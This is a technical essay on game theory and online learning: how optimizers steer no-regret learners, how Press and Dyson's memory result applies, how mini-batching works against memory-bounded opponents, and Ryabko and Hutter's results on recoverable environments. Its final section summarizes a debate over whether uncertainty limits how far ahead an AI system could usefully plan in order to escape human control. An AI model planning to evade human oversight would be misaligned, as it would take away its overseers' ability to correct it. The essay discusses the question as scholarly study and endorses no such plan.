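| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The optimizer wants the learner to play Third, which always gives the learner 0. Some algorithms with low external regret can end up playing it. Suppose the optimizer plays B against Second in half the rounds and A against Third in the other half. The learner earns 0.5 a round, and it would have earned no more by always playing First or always playing Second. The optimizer earns 2 a round, twice the Stackelberg value of 1. A mean-based learner almost never plays Third, because in any history Third has averaged 0 while either First or Second has averaged at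 least 0.5. The optimizer therefore can't get more than 1 a round against such a learner.

So the two-phase plan works only if the action the optimizer wants the learner to take is the best response to some mix of the optimizer's moves. Right meets this condition in the earlier game, but Third doesn't meet it here. Brown and colleagues generalize this to an upper limit on what any optimizer can earn from a mean-based learner. In some games, that limit is above the Stackelberg value.

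Even in zero-sum games the optimizer can gain a little. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) analyses a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights and shows that the optimizer does best by playing one constant mix. This earns at most ln(m)/η more than the value of the game over the whole interaction, where m is now the number of the learner's actions. With three actions and η = 0.05, the limit is about 22. In a game with separate rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1, the best plan can earn up to ηT/2 more than that, or another 250 over 10,000 rounds. Designers usually lower η as T grows, and if they do so in proportion to 1/√T, both gains become negligible per round.

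### How hard it is to find the best plan

A mean-based learner responds only to its totals, so Deng and colleagues could treat the optimizer's task as a steering problem. The totals are the coordinates of a point that the optimizer steers. Only the differences between the totals matter, so with three actions the point can be drawn on a plane, which divides into three regions according to which action has the highest total. In the two-phase plan, the point starts where the regions meet, moves into Left's region, turns back through Right's and stops at the border of Mid's. Deng and colleagues conjectured that the best plan always has a simple shape, with no more steps than the learner has actions, but they left open how to find it.

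Later work shows that no efficient method exists for games in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Assos and colleagues proved a first version in 2024 for fictitious play, a learner that always plays the action with the highest total. No algorithm can get within an arbitrary fraction ε of the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the game, T and 1/ε. The proof encodes the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. Assos and colleagues acknowledge that the proof separates a best total of T from one of T − 1, a difference that hardly matters in a long game, and that fictitious play doesn't guarantee low regret.

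*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) removed both limits by proving that an efficient optimizer facing multiplicative weights must, in some games, fall short of the best plan by an amount proportional to T. The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to every deterministic mean-based learner whose δ shrinks fast enough, and showed that letting the optimizer randomize doesn't help.

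Their construction resembles the two-phase plan repeated many times. The optimizer "activates" an option by building up a record in the learner's totals, then "harvests" it for reward. Other actions of the learner work as alarms that limit the reward if the optimizer has activated incompatible options. The problem is hard because the optimizer must choose a large set of options that don't trigger the alarms.

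A designer can take little reassurance from these results. They cover only the worst games, in which the number of actions grows as a power of T, so they don't apply to a small game like the one with Top and Bottom. They also cover only near-optimal plans, and an optimizer can profit from a mediocre one. It can compute its Stackelberg strategy efficiently by linear programming, and Deng and colleagues found their two-phase plan by hand. The 2025 paper also lists cases in which researchers have found efficient plans, including auctions, contracts and games where each side has two actions.

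One case on that list is a learner with a small bounded memory. In this respect a long memory makes the optimizer's task harder, and it can help the learner further if the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs. Such an optimizer has to discover how the learner responds to each of its moves. Against a mean-based learner, it may have to play a move until that move outweighs the rest of the history before it sees the response. Brown and colleagues construct games in which, against at least one mean-based algorithm, the number of rounds needed grows by a factor of at least 3/2 with each move tested. Over 50 moves, that compounds to a factor of more than 600 million. Against learners with low swap regret, the number of rounds in the same games grows only polynomially.

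### Press and Dyson's memory result

A well-known theorem seems to show that planners like these should have no advantage. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) considered two players, X and Y, who repeat the same game indefinitely. X's move depends only on the previous round, while Y may use any amount of history. Press and Dyson proved that for every long-memory strategy of Y's, some strategy with one round of memory gives Y exactly the same results against X.

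Let H₀ be the previous round, which both players remember, and H₁ the older history, which only Y remembers. The average payoffs depend only on how often each pair of moves (x, y) occurs, and this frequency is

Σ P(x | H₀) · P(y | H₀, H₁) · P(H₀, H₁) = Σ P(x | H₀) · P(y | H₀) · P(H₀),

where the first sum runs over H₀ and H₁ and the second over H₀ alone. X's probabilities don't involve H₁, so the older history simply averages out of Y's. Suppose that Y consults the last 1,000 rounds, and that after a round of mutual cooperation this leads him to cooperate 70% of the time. He would do just as well against X by cooperating at random with a probability of 70% after mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson conclude that the more forgetful player determines how much of the history can matter.

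A defender of short horizons could argue from this that a player who remembers only the last round can't be outplayed by one who remembers every round. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) offers some support by describing strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that respond only to the last n rounds and can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, even if the opponent has a longer memory.

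The theorem shows only that a short-memory opponent can do anything to a forgetful player that a long-memory opponent can. She can still be exploited. For example, a player who always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no memory, and an opponent who always defects exploits her in every round without needing memory either.

More importantly, the proof requires X's strategy to be fixed, and a learner's strategy changes. Suppose the previous round of the two-phase game was Bottom against Left. After 5,100 rounds, the learner plays Left again because Left's total is still 400 higher. After 5,500 rounds, with the same previous round, the learner is about to switch to Right. Its next move depends on the totals, which include older history, so P(x | H₀) must become P(x | H₀, H₁), and the older history no longer averages out. This holds even for a learner that credits each action with only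 one round's payoff, if it adds up those payoffs over the whole game. For the theorem, a player's memory includes anything from the past that affects its next move, such as the weights of a learning algorithm.

Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, states a related condition that the longer of the two players' memories must be short compared with the number of rounds, so that the averages have time to settle. A mean-based learner does not meet this condition, because its memory is as long as the game.

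Press and Dyson show how an opponent can lead a learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and when one player exploits the other, the exploiter gets 5 and the other gets 0. One player, X, can choose a fixed rule, based only on the previous round, that makes her average gain above 1 any chosen multiple of her opponent Y's, whatever Y does. For a multiple of 3, one such rule has her cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after Y has exploited her, 7/26 after she has exploited him, and 0 after mutual defection. Y's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives him an average of 1.91 a round and X 3.73.

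They then let Y learn by changing his strategy in small steps, each of which raised his own score, while X kept to a rule with a multiple of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, and in many more they tried, Y ended up at the best outcome for X, which gave her 3.94 a round and him 1.59. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens. Every step Y took was correct given X's rule, since always defecting would have earned him only 1. But he didn't consider that X had chosen the rule because he would adapt to it.

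X can also vary her rule over time. She can force Y's average score to any value between 1 and 3, so Press and Dyson suggest that she could make his score depend on some arbitrary property of his last 1,000 moves and train him to display that property. This is closer to what the optimizer does in the two-phase game, because X then shapes the record from which Y learns.

Extortion of this kind works only against a player who adapts. Shulman points out that tit-for-tat, which ignores payoffs, responds to an extortionate rule with a cycle of mutual defection that leaves the extortioner with little. He also reports a computer tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran with about 20 strategies. An extortionate rule with a multiple of 2 won more matches than any other strategy except "always defect", but it came second to last in total points.

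## The view that the assumption holds when the opponent forgets

If an opponent forgets the learner's actions after m rounds, those actions can't have consequences any later, so the learner can correctly assume that consequences arrive within m rounds. The impossibility theorem of Arora and colleagues concerns opponents with unlimited memory. They also proved that a learner can keep its policy regret low against any m-memory-bounded opponent. Their method works for bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, and can use any bandit algorithm that has low external regret against adaptive opponents.

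### Holding one action long enough

The method, mini-batching, divides the T rounds into batches of τ rounds and runs an ordinary algorithm such as EXP3 once per batch:

1. At the start of a batch, the algorithm picks an action.
2. The learner plays that action in all τ rounds, and the algorithm doesn't update in the meantime.
3. At the end, the learner gives the algorithm the average loss over the batch, and the algorithm updates as if it had played a single round.

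Suppose the ordinary algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J). If τ is greater than m, the policy regret of the batched version, measured against any constant action, is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The proof compares the learner with one that always plays some action y. The ordinary algorithm's guarantee uses a slightly different comparison, with a learner that switches to y for one batch after the actions actually played before it. In the first m rounds of that batch, the opponent still remembers earlier actions, so the losses may differ from those of a learner that had always played y. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so the difference is at most m per batch, or Tm/τ over all T/τ batches. From round m+1, the opponent remembers only y and must respond as if the learner had always played it. The first term of the bound is the algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied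 by τ because each batch's loss is averaged over τ rounds. The final τ accounts for an incomplete batch at the end.

Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, which raises the first. For EXP3 with k actions, R(J) = √(7Jk log k), so the first term is √(7k log k · Tτ). If τ grows in proportion to T^(1/3), the first two terms both grow as T^(2/3), and the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues didn't know whether any algorithm could improve on this rate. Wan, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback*, point out that a 2014 construction by Dekel and colleagues shows that none can, apart from logarithmic factors.

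A learner could instead treat each possible sequence of its last m actions as a separate situation and learn what to do in each. With two actions and m = 20, there are more than a million situations. Mini-batching avoids having to learn them separately because the learner repeats one action long enough to make its recent history uniform.

If the learner knows m, it can also ignore the first m losses in each batch. The remaining losses depend only on the batch's own action, so the algorithm in effect faces an oblivious opponent. The learner makes the short-range assumption true by playing each action long enough for its consequences to arrive before it switches. Arora and colleagues compare bounded memory with the assumption that a learner can recover quickly from mistakes, because a mistake causes no further loss once the opponent has forgotten it.

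### Batches in the accept/refuse game

In the accept/refuse game, a learner with a ten-round window came to prefer accepting, which gives it 1 at once and costs it 3 after 20 rounds. Suppose that it now plays in batches of τ = 100. A batch of acceptances brings in 100. The penalties in its last 80 rounds come from the batch itself and total 240, while any penalties in its first 20 rounds come from the batch before. The average payoffs per round are:

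| Current batch | After a batch of refusals | After a batch of acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Refuse | 0 | −0.6 |

If accepting and refusing batches alternate, the learner records −1.4 for accepting and −0.6 for refusing, so it finds the right action. If it chooses each batch's action independently with equal probability, the averages are −1.7 and −0.3, a clearer difference. If it knows that m = 20 and ignores the first 20 rounds of each batch, it records −2 and 0, the true long-run values.

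If the opponent raises the delay to 200 rounds and the learner keeps its batches at 100, each penalty arrives two batches after the acceptance that caused it. Suppose the learner chooses each batch's action independently and accepts in half of them. The penalties then average 1.5 a round whatever the current batch's action. Accepting averages 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and refusing averages −1.5, so accepting looks better by 1, as it did with the ten-round window. Strict alternation would happen to show correctly that refusing is better, because batches two apart would share the same action. At a delay of 300 rounds, though, alternation would make accepting average 1 and refusing −3.

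This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires τ to exceed m. But the guarantee can be weak even when it does. With a million rounds, two actions and EXP3's bound, the batch length that minimizes the bound for m = 20 is about 550 rounds. The bound is then about 0.11 a round, with 0.07 from the first term and 0.04 from the second. For m = 2,000, the best batch length is about 11,500 rounds and the bound is 0.52 a round.

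Losses run from 0 to 1, and each acceptance adds a net 0.5 to the learner's loss. With a bound of 0.11, the learner therefore accepts in at most about 22% of rounds on average, but with a bound of 0.52 it could accept in every round. With the best choice of τ, the bound per round depends only on the ratio of m to T, so the learner would need 100 million rounds against the longer memory to get the same guarantee of 0.11.

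These figures are for a learner that knows m when it chooses τ. Arora and colleagues' standard setting for EXP3 doesn't use m, and in this example it makes each batch about 47 rounds long. The bound is then 0.45 a round for m = 20. For m = 2,000 there is no guarantee until T passes about 78 billion, when the standard batch becomes longer than the opponent's memory.

The guarantee also compares the learner only with constant actions. In Malik and colleagues' game, which penalizes only repetition, a learner that plays in batches of 100 has a loss of 1 in at least 99 rounds of every batch. Arora and colleagues extend their bound to comparison sequences with a fixed number of switches, s, which adds sτ to the bound, but this doesn't cover a sequence that switches every round. Forgetting also doesn't protect a learner from Deng and colleagues' two-phase plan, which works even with a memory of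 m = 0.

### Losses that spread over later rounds

Unlike the penalty in the accept/refuse game, many consequences arrive in parts. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner whose every action causes a total loss of at most 1, spread over the current round and up to d later ones. In each round the learner sees only the sum of the losses that arrive, and can't tell which action caused which part. An advertiser who runs several campaigns and sees only total sales has the same difficulty. The opponent here is oblivious, which means it fixes in advance how much loss each action will cause and when.

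If the learner knows d, it can repeat each action for a block of at least 2d+1 rounds. In the first d rounds of a block, some losses may come from earlier actions. In the last d+1 rounds, every loss comes from the current action, and the learner updates only on those rounds. With blocks of a fixed length, an opponent could concentrate losses in the first half of each block, where the learner isn't measuring them. The learner prevents this by ending its blocks at random times.

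With a suitable base algorithm, the regret is of order √((d+1)kT), and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With 10 actions, d = 20 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 14,500, ignoring constants. If each delayed loss were labeled with the action that caused it, the figure would be about 5,500, and without any delay, about 3,200. Even the largest figure is only 0.0145 per round. This suggests that a designer who knows an upper limit on delays doesn't need an accurate prior over delays below that limit, as long as nobody chooses the delays in response to the learner.

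Wan and colleagues consider an opponent that responds to the learner. The size of each loss may depend only on the last m actions, but the opponent can decide how to spread the loss after seeing everything the learner has done. Random block endings no longer help, because the opponent can see when the learner last changed its action. Plain mini-batching still works if τ exceeds both m and d. The second term of the bound then grows with the larger of m and d, and with EXP3 the policy regret is again of order T^(2/3).

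External regret is useless as a measure here. Wan and colleagues describe a game with two actions, one of which the opponent secretly marks at random. In odd rounds, the marked action has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, but the opponent delays the loss by one round. In even rounds, both actions have a loss of 1 if the learner played the marked action in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the learner plays, it sees losses of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. It therefore can't identify the marked action, and its expected external regret over T rounds is T/4. But its total loss is always T/2, so its policy regret is zero.

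Wan and colleagues also prove that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate against a responsive delay, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds even if the opponent fixes every action's total loss in advance and can postpone part of it by only one round. In their construction, one action is better than the others by a small amount ε. The opponent keeps a reserve of postponed loss and uses it to make the observed loss the same whichever action the learner plays.

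While the opponent shows the higher figure, each play of the better action uses up at most ε of the reserve. When the reserve is nearly empty, the opponent must start showing the lower figure, and plays of the worse actions then refill it. The learner can get information only from these changes, which are hard to notice because the losses also drift at random. With ε = 0.01, the learner must play the better action at least 23 times to empty the reserve once.

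Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. So, ignoring constants and logarithms, an opponent that responds to the learner can make the learner's regret about ten times as large with only a one-round delay. A designer who considers only how long delays can be would miss this.

### An opponent that keeps notes in its own moves

The theorem for mini-batching needs the learner's actions to stop affecting its losses after m rounds. The main objection is that limiting what the opponent remembers does not guarantee this. An opponent that leaves reminders in its own moves, like the one Blocki and colleagues described, breaks the condition even if it recalls only the last round. Liu and colleagues develop the objection for repeated games and work out which limits on memory would be enough.

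They first replace the measure of success with repeated policy regret. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of both sides' moves. Repeated policy regret is the learner's expected loss minus the loss it would have had with the best alternative sequence of strategies, if the opponent had applied its own strategies to the resulting history. In the 2012 definition the alternative is a fixed list of actions, but here it can react to the opponent and change over time. Two players who both use tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma do well by this measure. Either could gain only by defecting in the last round, which in Liu and colleagues' version gains at most 0.4 over the whole game.

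Liu and colleagues then prove that no learner can guarantee low regret of this kind without three restrictions, two of which apply to the alternative strategies. Suppose the learner guesses the side of a coin each round, and the opponent always shows the side that the learner is less likely to guess. The learner is wrong at least half the time, while an alternative that could change freely from round to round would always be right. The alternative must therefore change slowly. It must also have imperfect recall, because a fixed strategy that counted the rounds could use the count to look up the right guess.

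The third restriction is that the opponent must have imperfect recall too. To prove it, Liu and colleagues add two moves, M₁ and M₂, to the opponent's side of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The learner's payoffs are:

| Learner's move | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent plays M₁ or M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent opens with M₁ or M₂. In round 2, it copies the learner's first move if it opened with M₁ and plays the opposite if it opened with M₂. From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous move. It never needs to remember more than one round, yet the learner's first move determines what it does for the rest of the game.

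The opponent knows how likely the learner is to open by cooperating, and chooses M₁ or M₂ so that it will defect from round 2 on with probability at least one half. The learner then averages at most 2.5 a round, because it can earn at most 1 against a defector and 4 against a cooperator. If it had played the constant action that suited the opponent's opening, it would have earned at least 3 a round. Over 10,000 rounds the difference is about 5,000. Mini-batching doesn't help, because only the learner's first move matters.

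The same problem arises if the opponent can keep notes anywhere else. Even with a small internal memory, it can act on old information by writing it down and reading it later.

### Memory that fades

Liu and colleagues exclude note-keeping by requiring the influence of older history to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the ratio of the probabilities that a player gives any action after each of them must lie between 1 − λ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − λ^(L+1)), where λ is a constant below 1. Their results for the simpler of their two practical algorithms require λ to be at most 1/(2(N+2)) for N players, which is 1/8 for two players.

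This condition is very strict. At λ = 1/8, an opponent that cooperates half the time after one history must cooperate between 44% and 56% of the time after every other history. If two histories differ only in what the learner did 20 rounds ago, the probability of any action can differ by only about one part in 10¹⁸. Tit-for-tat violates the condition for every λ below 1, because it cooperates with certainty after some histories and never after others. So does an opponent that always takes 3 exactly 20 rounds after an acceptance and otherwise takes nothing.

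If both players in a two-player game satisfy the condition at λ = 1/8, a learner can safely consider only the last 20 rounds, because it then misjudges its expected loss in any round by at most about 0.0001. But requiring this condition largely amounts to assuming that consequences arrive soon, since an opponent whose responses fade this quickly can hardly delay them.

Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve low regret if memory fades on both sides, the alternatives change slowly, and the learner can solve a hard, non-convex optimization problem. They call fading memory "almost necessary" because they prove only that recall must be imperfect in some way. They also give two weaker results that don't require solving the optimization problem. One algorithm guarantees low regret only against alternatives that depart from the learner's strategy in one round at a time. The other minimizes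 repeated policy regret itself, but requires the opponents to change their strategies slowly as well.

Even when the opponent's memory fades, a learner that looks further back has more to learn. The first algorithm's bound contains an error term that shrinks as its window w grows, and a learning term multiplied by the number of possible pairs of moves raised to the power w+1. With two players and two moves each, w = 3 gives an error term of 0.15 and a multiplier of 256. Raising w to 10 cuts the error term to 0.006 but raises the multiplier to about 4.2 million.

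*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* gets a better rate by assuming more about how the opponent responds. In these games each side sees only part of the current state, and the learner chooses a policy for each episode. The opponent responds to the learner's last m policies by a fixed rule, which must give similar responses to similar policies. The rule can't depend on the opponent's own earlier behaviour, so the opponent can't use that behaviour to carry information from one episode to the next. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state.

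Under these conditions, the policy regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The learner keeps a set of models that fit its data and chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. It first plays that policy for m−1 episodes and ignores the data from them, so that the opponent's response can settle. It then plays the policy for more episodes, up to a limit that doubles with each phase (2, 4, 8 and so on). If the new data contradict the chosen model, it ends the phase early. Without this test, it might keep a bad policy for a fixed share of all episodes.

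With m = 20 and a million episodes, about 20 phases run to their full length, and settling takes about 400 episodes in total, plus 19 more for each phase that ends early. Mini-batching with τ = 550 uses about 1,800 batches in a million rounds, and the opponent may still be responding to earlier actions in about 36,000 of them. The newer algorithm needs fewer changes because it learns the opponent's rule and doesn't have to allow for arbitrary losses. But its guarantee covers only how much data it needs, since planning in such games is computationally very hard in general.

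The paper also covers an opponent whose memory fades by a constant factor each episode. The learner then keeps each policy for a settling period of about log(2T)/(1−λ) episodes, where λ is now the fraction of its memory that the opponent retains each episode. For a million episodes, this is about 145 episodes at λ = 0.9 and about 1,450 at λ = 0.99. So the learner must know roughly how fast the opponent forgets, just as the main algorithm takes m as an input.

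### Who could verify the bound

The learner can't establish such a bound from its own data. Suppose it runs 10,000 rounds of tests and finds that its actions never affect its losses more than 20 rounds later. An opponent with m = 20 would produce that result, but so would an opponent that waits 15,000 rounds before it responds, or one that behaves forgetfully until the tests stop. Longer tests don't solve the problem, because an opponent could wait even longer to respond.

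The opponent also has a reason to exceed whatever bound the learner assumes. Suppose the opponent in the accept/refuse game gains whatever the learner loses. If the learner uses batches of 550 rounds and has learned to refuse, an opponent with a delay of 20 gains nothing. If the opponent had used a delay of 550 or more from the start, the learner could have settled on accepting, and the opponent would gain 2 a round. A delay of 550 only requires the opponent to remember 550 yes-or-no choices, which takes fewer than 70 bytes. The memory required is therefore unlikely to keep a real opponent within the bound.

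Someone who can inspect or control the opponent has a better basis for the assumption. Liu and colleagues note that several standard learning algorithms forget in the way their condition requires, so an inspector who could confirm that the opponent runs one of these would have grounds for assuming a short horizon. The inspector would also have to check that the opponent can't store information in its moves or in outside records, and that nobody can replace the algorithm later. A platform that matches the two sides could enforce a bound itself by hiding the learner's identity, so that the opponent can't connect past actions with the learner it now faces. Without such an inspector or platform, the designer has to rely on the opponent's own report of how long its memory is, and the opponent benefits if that report understates it.

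## The view that the assumption holds when mistakes can be undone and long plans fail

A learner that can't rule out a long memory in its opponent might still be protected by its environment. If it can easily repair the damage from early errors, it can tolerate learning about late consequences by suffering a few of them. And if events are too unpredictable for anyone to plan a harm far into the future, most late consequences may never come.

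### Environments that forgive

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) ask how forgiving an environment must be for a learner to do well in it. They place no limit on anyone's memory. In each round the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward, whose probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some list of possible ones. Its score is its average reward per round as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

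An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still achieve the same upper limiting average as the best policy could have from the start. The upper limiting average is the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, even if it drops in between.

Value-stability is stricter. Suppose that A has made k moves, possibly all bad, and then learns exactly what the environment is, while B has played optimally from the beginning. The environment is value-stable if A can match B from then on, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. Formally, for every ε > 0 and every history of k rounds, A must have a policy such that

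P( B's expected reward over the next n rounds − A's reward > d(k, ε) + nε ) ≤ φ(n, ε),

where d(k, ε)/k shrinks to zero as k grows and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n is finite. Because φ doesn't depend on the history, A's risk of bad luck must fade equally fast whatever A did before. A recovery cost of √k meets the condition, since it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. A cost of k/100 starts at the same 100 but reaches 10,000, so it fails.

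Many standard models are value-stable, including any finite Markov decision process (an environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action) in which some policy visits every state again and again. An environment is also value-stable if the expected reward lost during recovery grows more slowly than k and the dependence between past and future rewards fades slightly faster than 1/k. This condition resembles the statistical idea of short memory.

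### Why recoverability alone is too weak

Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable list of recoverable environments, some policy's running average reward comes infinitely often within any chosen distance of the best possible level. The average may fall far below that level in between, and they give a list on which every policy must either have such drops or miss a better option.

In every environment on the list, action *a* gives a reward of 1. In one of them, action *b* always gives 0. The others are numbered s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In environment s, *b* gives 2 once the agent has played *a* at least s times and has played *b* more times in a row than it has played *a* in total. Until then, *b* gives 0.

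An agent that has played *a* 1,000 times must now play *b* 1,001 times in a row to find out whether *b* will earn anything. If it doesn't, the agent's average has dropped from 1 to 0.5, and it has ruled out only the environments up to s = 1,000. It needs another 98,099 plays of *a* to bring the average back to 0.99. The next test then takes 99,100 rounds and cuts the average to 0.5 again. But if the agent ever stops testing, there is some environment in which it earns 1 a round forever when it could have earned 2.

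All these environments are recoverable, but the reward lost during recovery grows in proportion to the agent's whole history, so the loss from a test never becomes small relative to what the agent has already earned. Value-stability isn't strictly necessary, though, because if the designer removes the environment in which *b* never yields reward, the agent can keep testing until *b* does.

### A policy that keeps testing better hypotheses

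For value-stable environments the result is much stronger. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable list of them, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average in every one. They had already proved this in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006), and the later paper added recoverability and a treatment of traps. When nothing is random, the policy works roughly as follows:

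1. The agent adopts the first hypothesis on the list that fits its history, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis until its average reward is within a small margin of what the hypothesis promises.
2. It then picks the first hypothesis that also fits the history but promises a higher average, and follows the best policy for that one.
3. If the rewards fall short, it discards the more promising hypothesis and tests another. If they keep up, it returns to the first step with a smaller margin and later repeats the test.

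The agent can't alternate between the same two hypotheses forever, because they predict different averages and the record must eventually contradict one of them. When the record contradicts the working hypothesis, the agent adopts the next one that fits. After finitely many changes it settles on the true environment, or on one it can't distinguish from the truth, but it keeps testing because it never knows that it has finished.

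In random environments, a history rarely contradicts a hypothesis outright. The agent therefore divides the probability that a hypothesis gave to the history by the probability under a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses. This ratio stays above some positive number for the true hypothesis and tends to zero for a hypothesis that the tests show to be false. The agent sets aside hypotheses whose ratio is below a threshold, which starts at ½ and halves when the working hypothesis fails, so a true hypothesis that was set aside through bad luck can return.

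Value-stability limits how long a fair test of a hypothesis has to last. A value-stable hypothesis implies that rewards will catch up after any history, with a loss of at most d(k) plus a small margin. Once the shortfall exceeds that, the agent can stop the test. If d(k) is √k, then after 10,000 rounds the agent must tolerate a shortfall equal to about 1% of the number of rounds played, and after a million rounds, about 0.1%.

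### Two ways to punish a defection

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows which opponents meet these conditions. With Press and Dyson's payoffs, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5.

Suppose an opponent cooperates until the learner defects, then defects for exactly ten rounds whatever the learner does, and then cooperates again. The learner's best long-run policy is to cooperate every time, which earns an average of 3 per round. A defection followed by ten rounds of mutual defection earns 15 over 11 rounds, or 1.36 per round. However badly the learner has played, the opponent will resume cooperating after at most ten more rounds. In each of those rounds the learner can earn 1 instead of 3, so it loses at most 20 while recovering. The environment is value-stable because this bound is constant.

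An opponent playing the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the learner first defects, then defects forever. The best average is again 3, but after a single defection the learner can never average more than 1, so the environment isn't even recoverable. For such cases Ryabko and Hutter define a worst-case value, the average that an agent can still secure after the most damaging history. They prove that, under a matching stability condition, some policy guarantees at least this much. The guarantee against grim trigger is 1 a round, which the learner could get by defecting in every round.

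The difference matters most when the learner doesn't know whom it faces. Suppose the opponent either follows grim trigger or always cooperates. Against the cooperator, the learner should always defect and earn 5 a round. But it can only find out which opponent it has by defecting, and if the opponent follows grim trigger, one defection permanently lowers the learner's average from 3 to 1. If it never defects, it earns 3 a round instead of 5 against the cooperator, so no policy achieves the best average against both.

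If the other possibility is the ten-round punisher, the learner can tell which type it faces by defecting once and observing the opponent's next move. A learner that then defects through the punishment loses 18 compared with steady cooperation, which is less than 0.002 a round over 10,000 rounds.

A temporary punishment can also be too long. Suppose the opponent punishes a defection in round k for the next k rounds. The learner can always return to an average of 3, so the environment is recoverable, but it can lose as much as 2k in reward before it does. The loss is about 20 for a defection in round 10 and about 20,000 for one in round 10,000, so this opponent isn't value-stable.

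### What forgiveness does for a short horizon

An environment can be value-stable even if consequences arrive late. In the accept/refuse game, a learner that stops accepting has at most 20 penalties still to come, so it loses at most 60 in reward while recovering. With a delay of 2,000 rounds, it loses at most 6,000, which is still a constant. Both versions are therefore value-stable, yet a learner with a ten-round window goes on accepting in both. The policy in the theorem succeeds because it checks its hypotheses against the whole history.

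The theorem therefore gives some support to a soft short-range assumption, but none to a hard one. A designer could list the hypotheses "acceptance has no penalty", "the penalty comes after one round", "after two rounds" and so on. Putting the short delays first reflects an expectation that effects are quick, and including the longer ones lets the learner discover otherwise. This application to priors is an inference from the theorem, and it works only if the true environment is on the list. The delay may even grow during the game, as long as it grows slowly enough. If an acceptance in round t brings a penalty √t rounds later, a learner that stops after 10,000 rounds has about 100 penalties outstanding and loses about 300.

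The list must also be countable, but it can still include every computable probability distribution, and therefore the behaviour of any opponent that is a computer program. Without this limit, even environments where every mistake can be undone can be impossible to learn. Ryabko and Hutter give the example of predicting the next symbol in an arbitrary sequence. Earlier mistakes don't prevent an agent that has learned the sequence from predicting it correctly, but for every policy there is some sequence on which it errs in every round.

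A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the infinite long run and gives no rate at which the learner approaches it. A learner that accepts from round 1 sees the first penalty after d rounds, by which time it has committed itself to a net loss of about 2d. That loss is about 40 if d is 20 and about 20 million if d is ten million, and the record looks perfect until the first penalty. Any finite loss disappears in an infinite average, so both cases count as complete successes under the theorem. A designer whose system will run for a million rounds learns nothing from the theorem about the case where d is ten million.

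### Whether anyone can aim that far ahead

Uncertainty might limit how far ahead an opponent can usefully plan. Some computer scientists argue that long-term planning brings little advantage in a complex world, though they were debating whether AI systems could escape human control, not how far back a learner should look.

The argument starts with forecasting. As a forecaster looks further ahead, less of the future can be predicted, and predicting the rest at first takes more skill. In the middle range, a sophisticated model beats a simple rule by a wide margin. Beyond some horizon, its errors level off at those of the simple rule. Weather models, for example, are far better than seasonal averages for tomorrow but hardly better for a day several months away. Companies and countries may be similar, because they consist of many unpredictable agents who react to each other. If so, elaborate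 plans full of moves and counter-moves lose their value when they extend too far ahead.

On this view, AI systems will have their greatest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, so an AI engineer would be worth more than an AI chief executive. Long-term planners may be possible to build, but they would have no overwhelming advantage over people with good short-term AI tools.

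Proponents of this view also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future chief executives and politicians scored lower than people who went into some professions with shorter planning horizons, such as medicine. They add that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If a system gets a reward only at the end, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, it reaches the reward 36% of the time in a 20-step task but only 0.6% of the time in a 100-step task.

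Critics objected to the comparison with chaos. They argued that a chaotic system's starting point stops mattering over time if the system stays within bounds, but that wealth and technology have been growing for centuries without settling into a stable pattern. Defenders of the argument answered that simple rules can predict such trends and that the rest is noise. The critics replied that processes run on many timescales at once, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do now.

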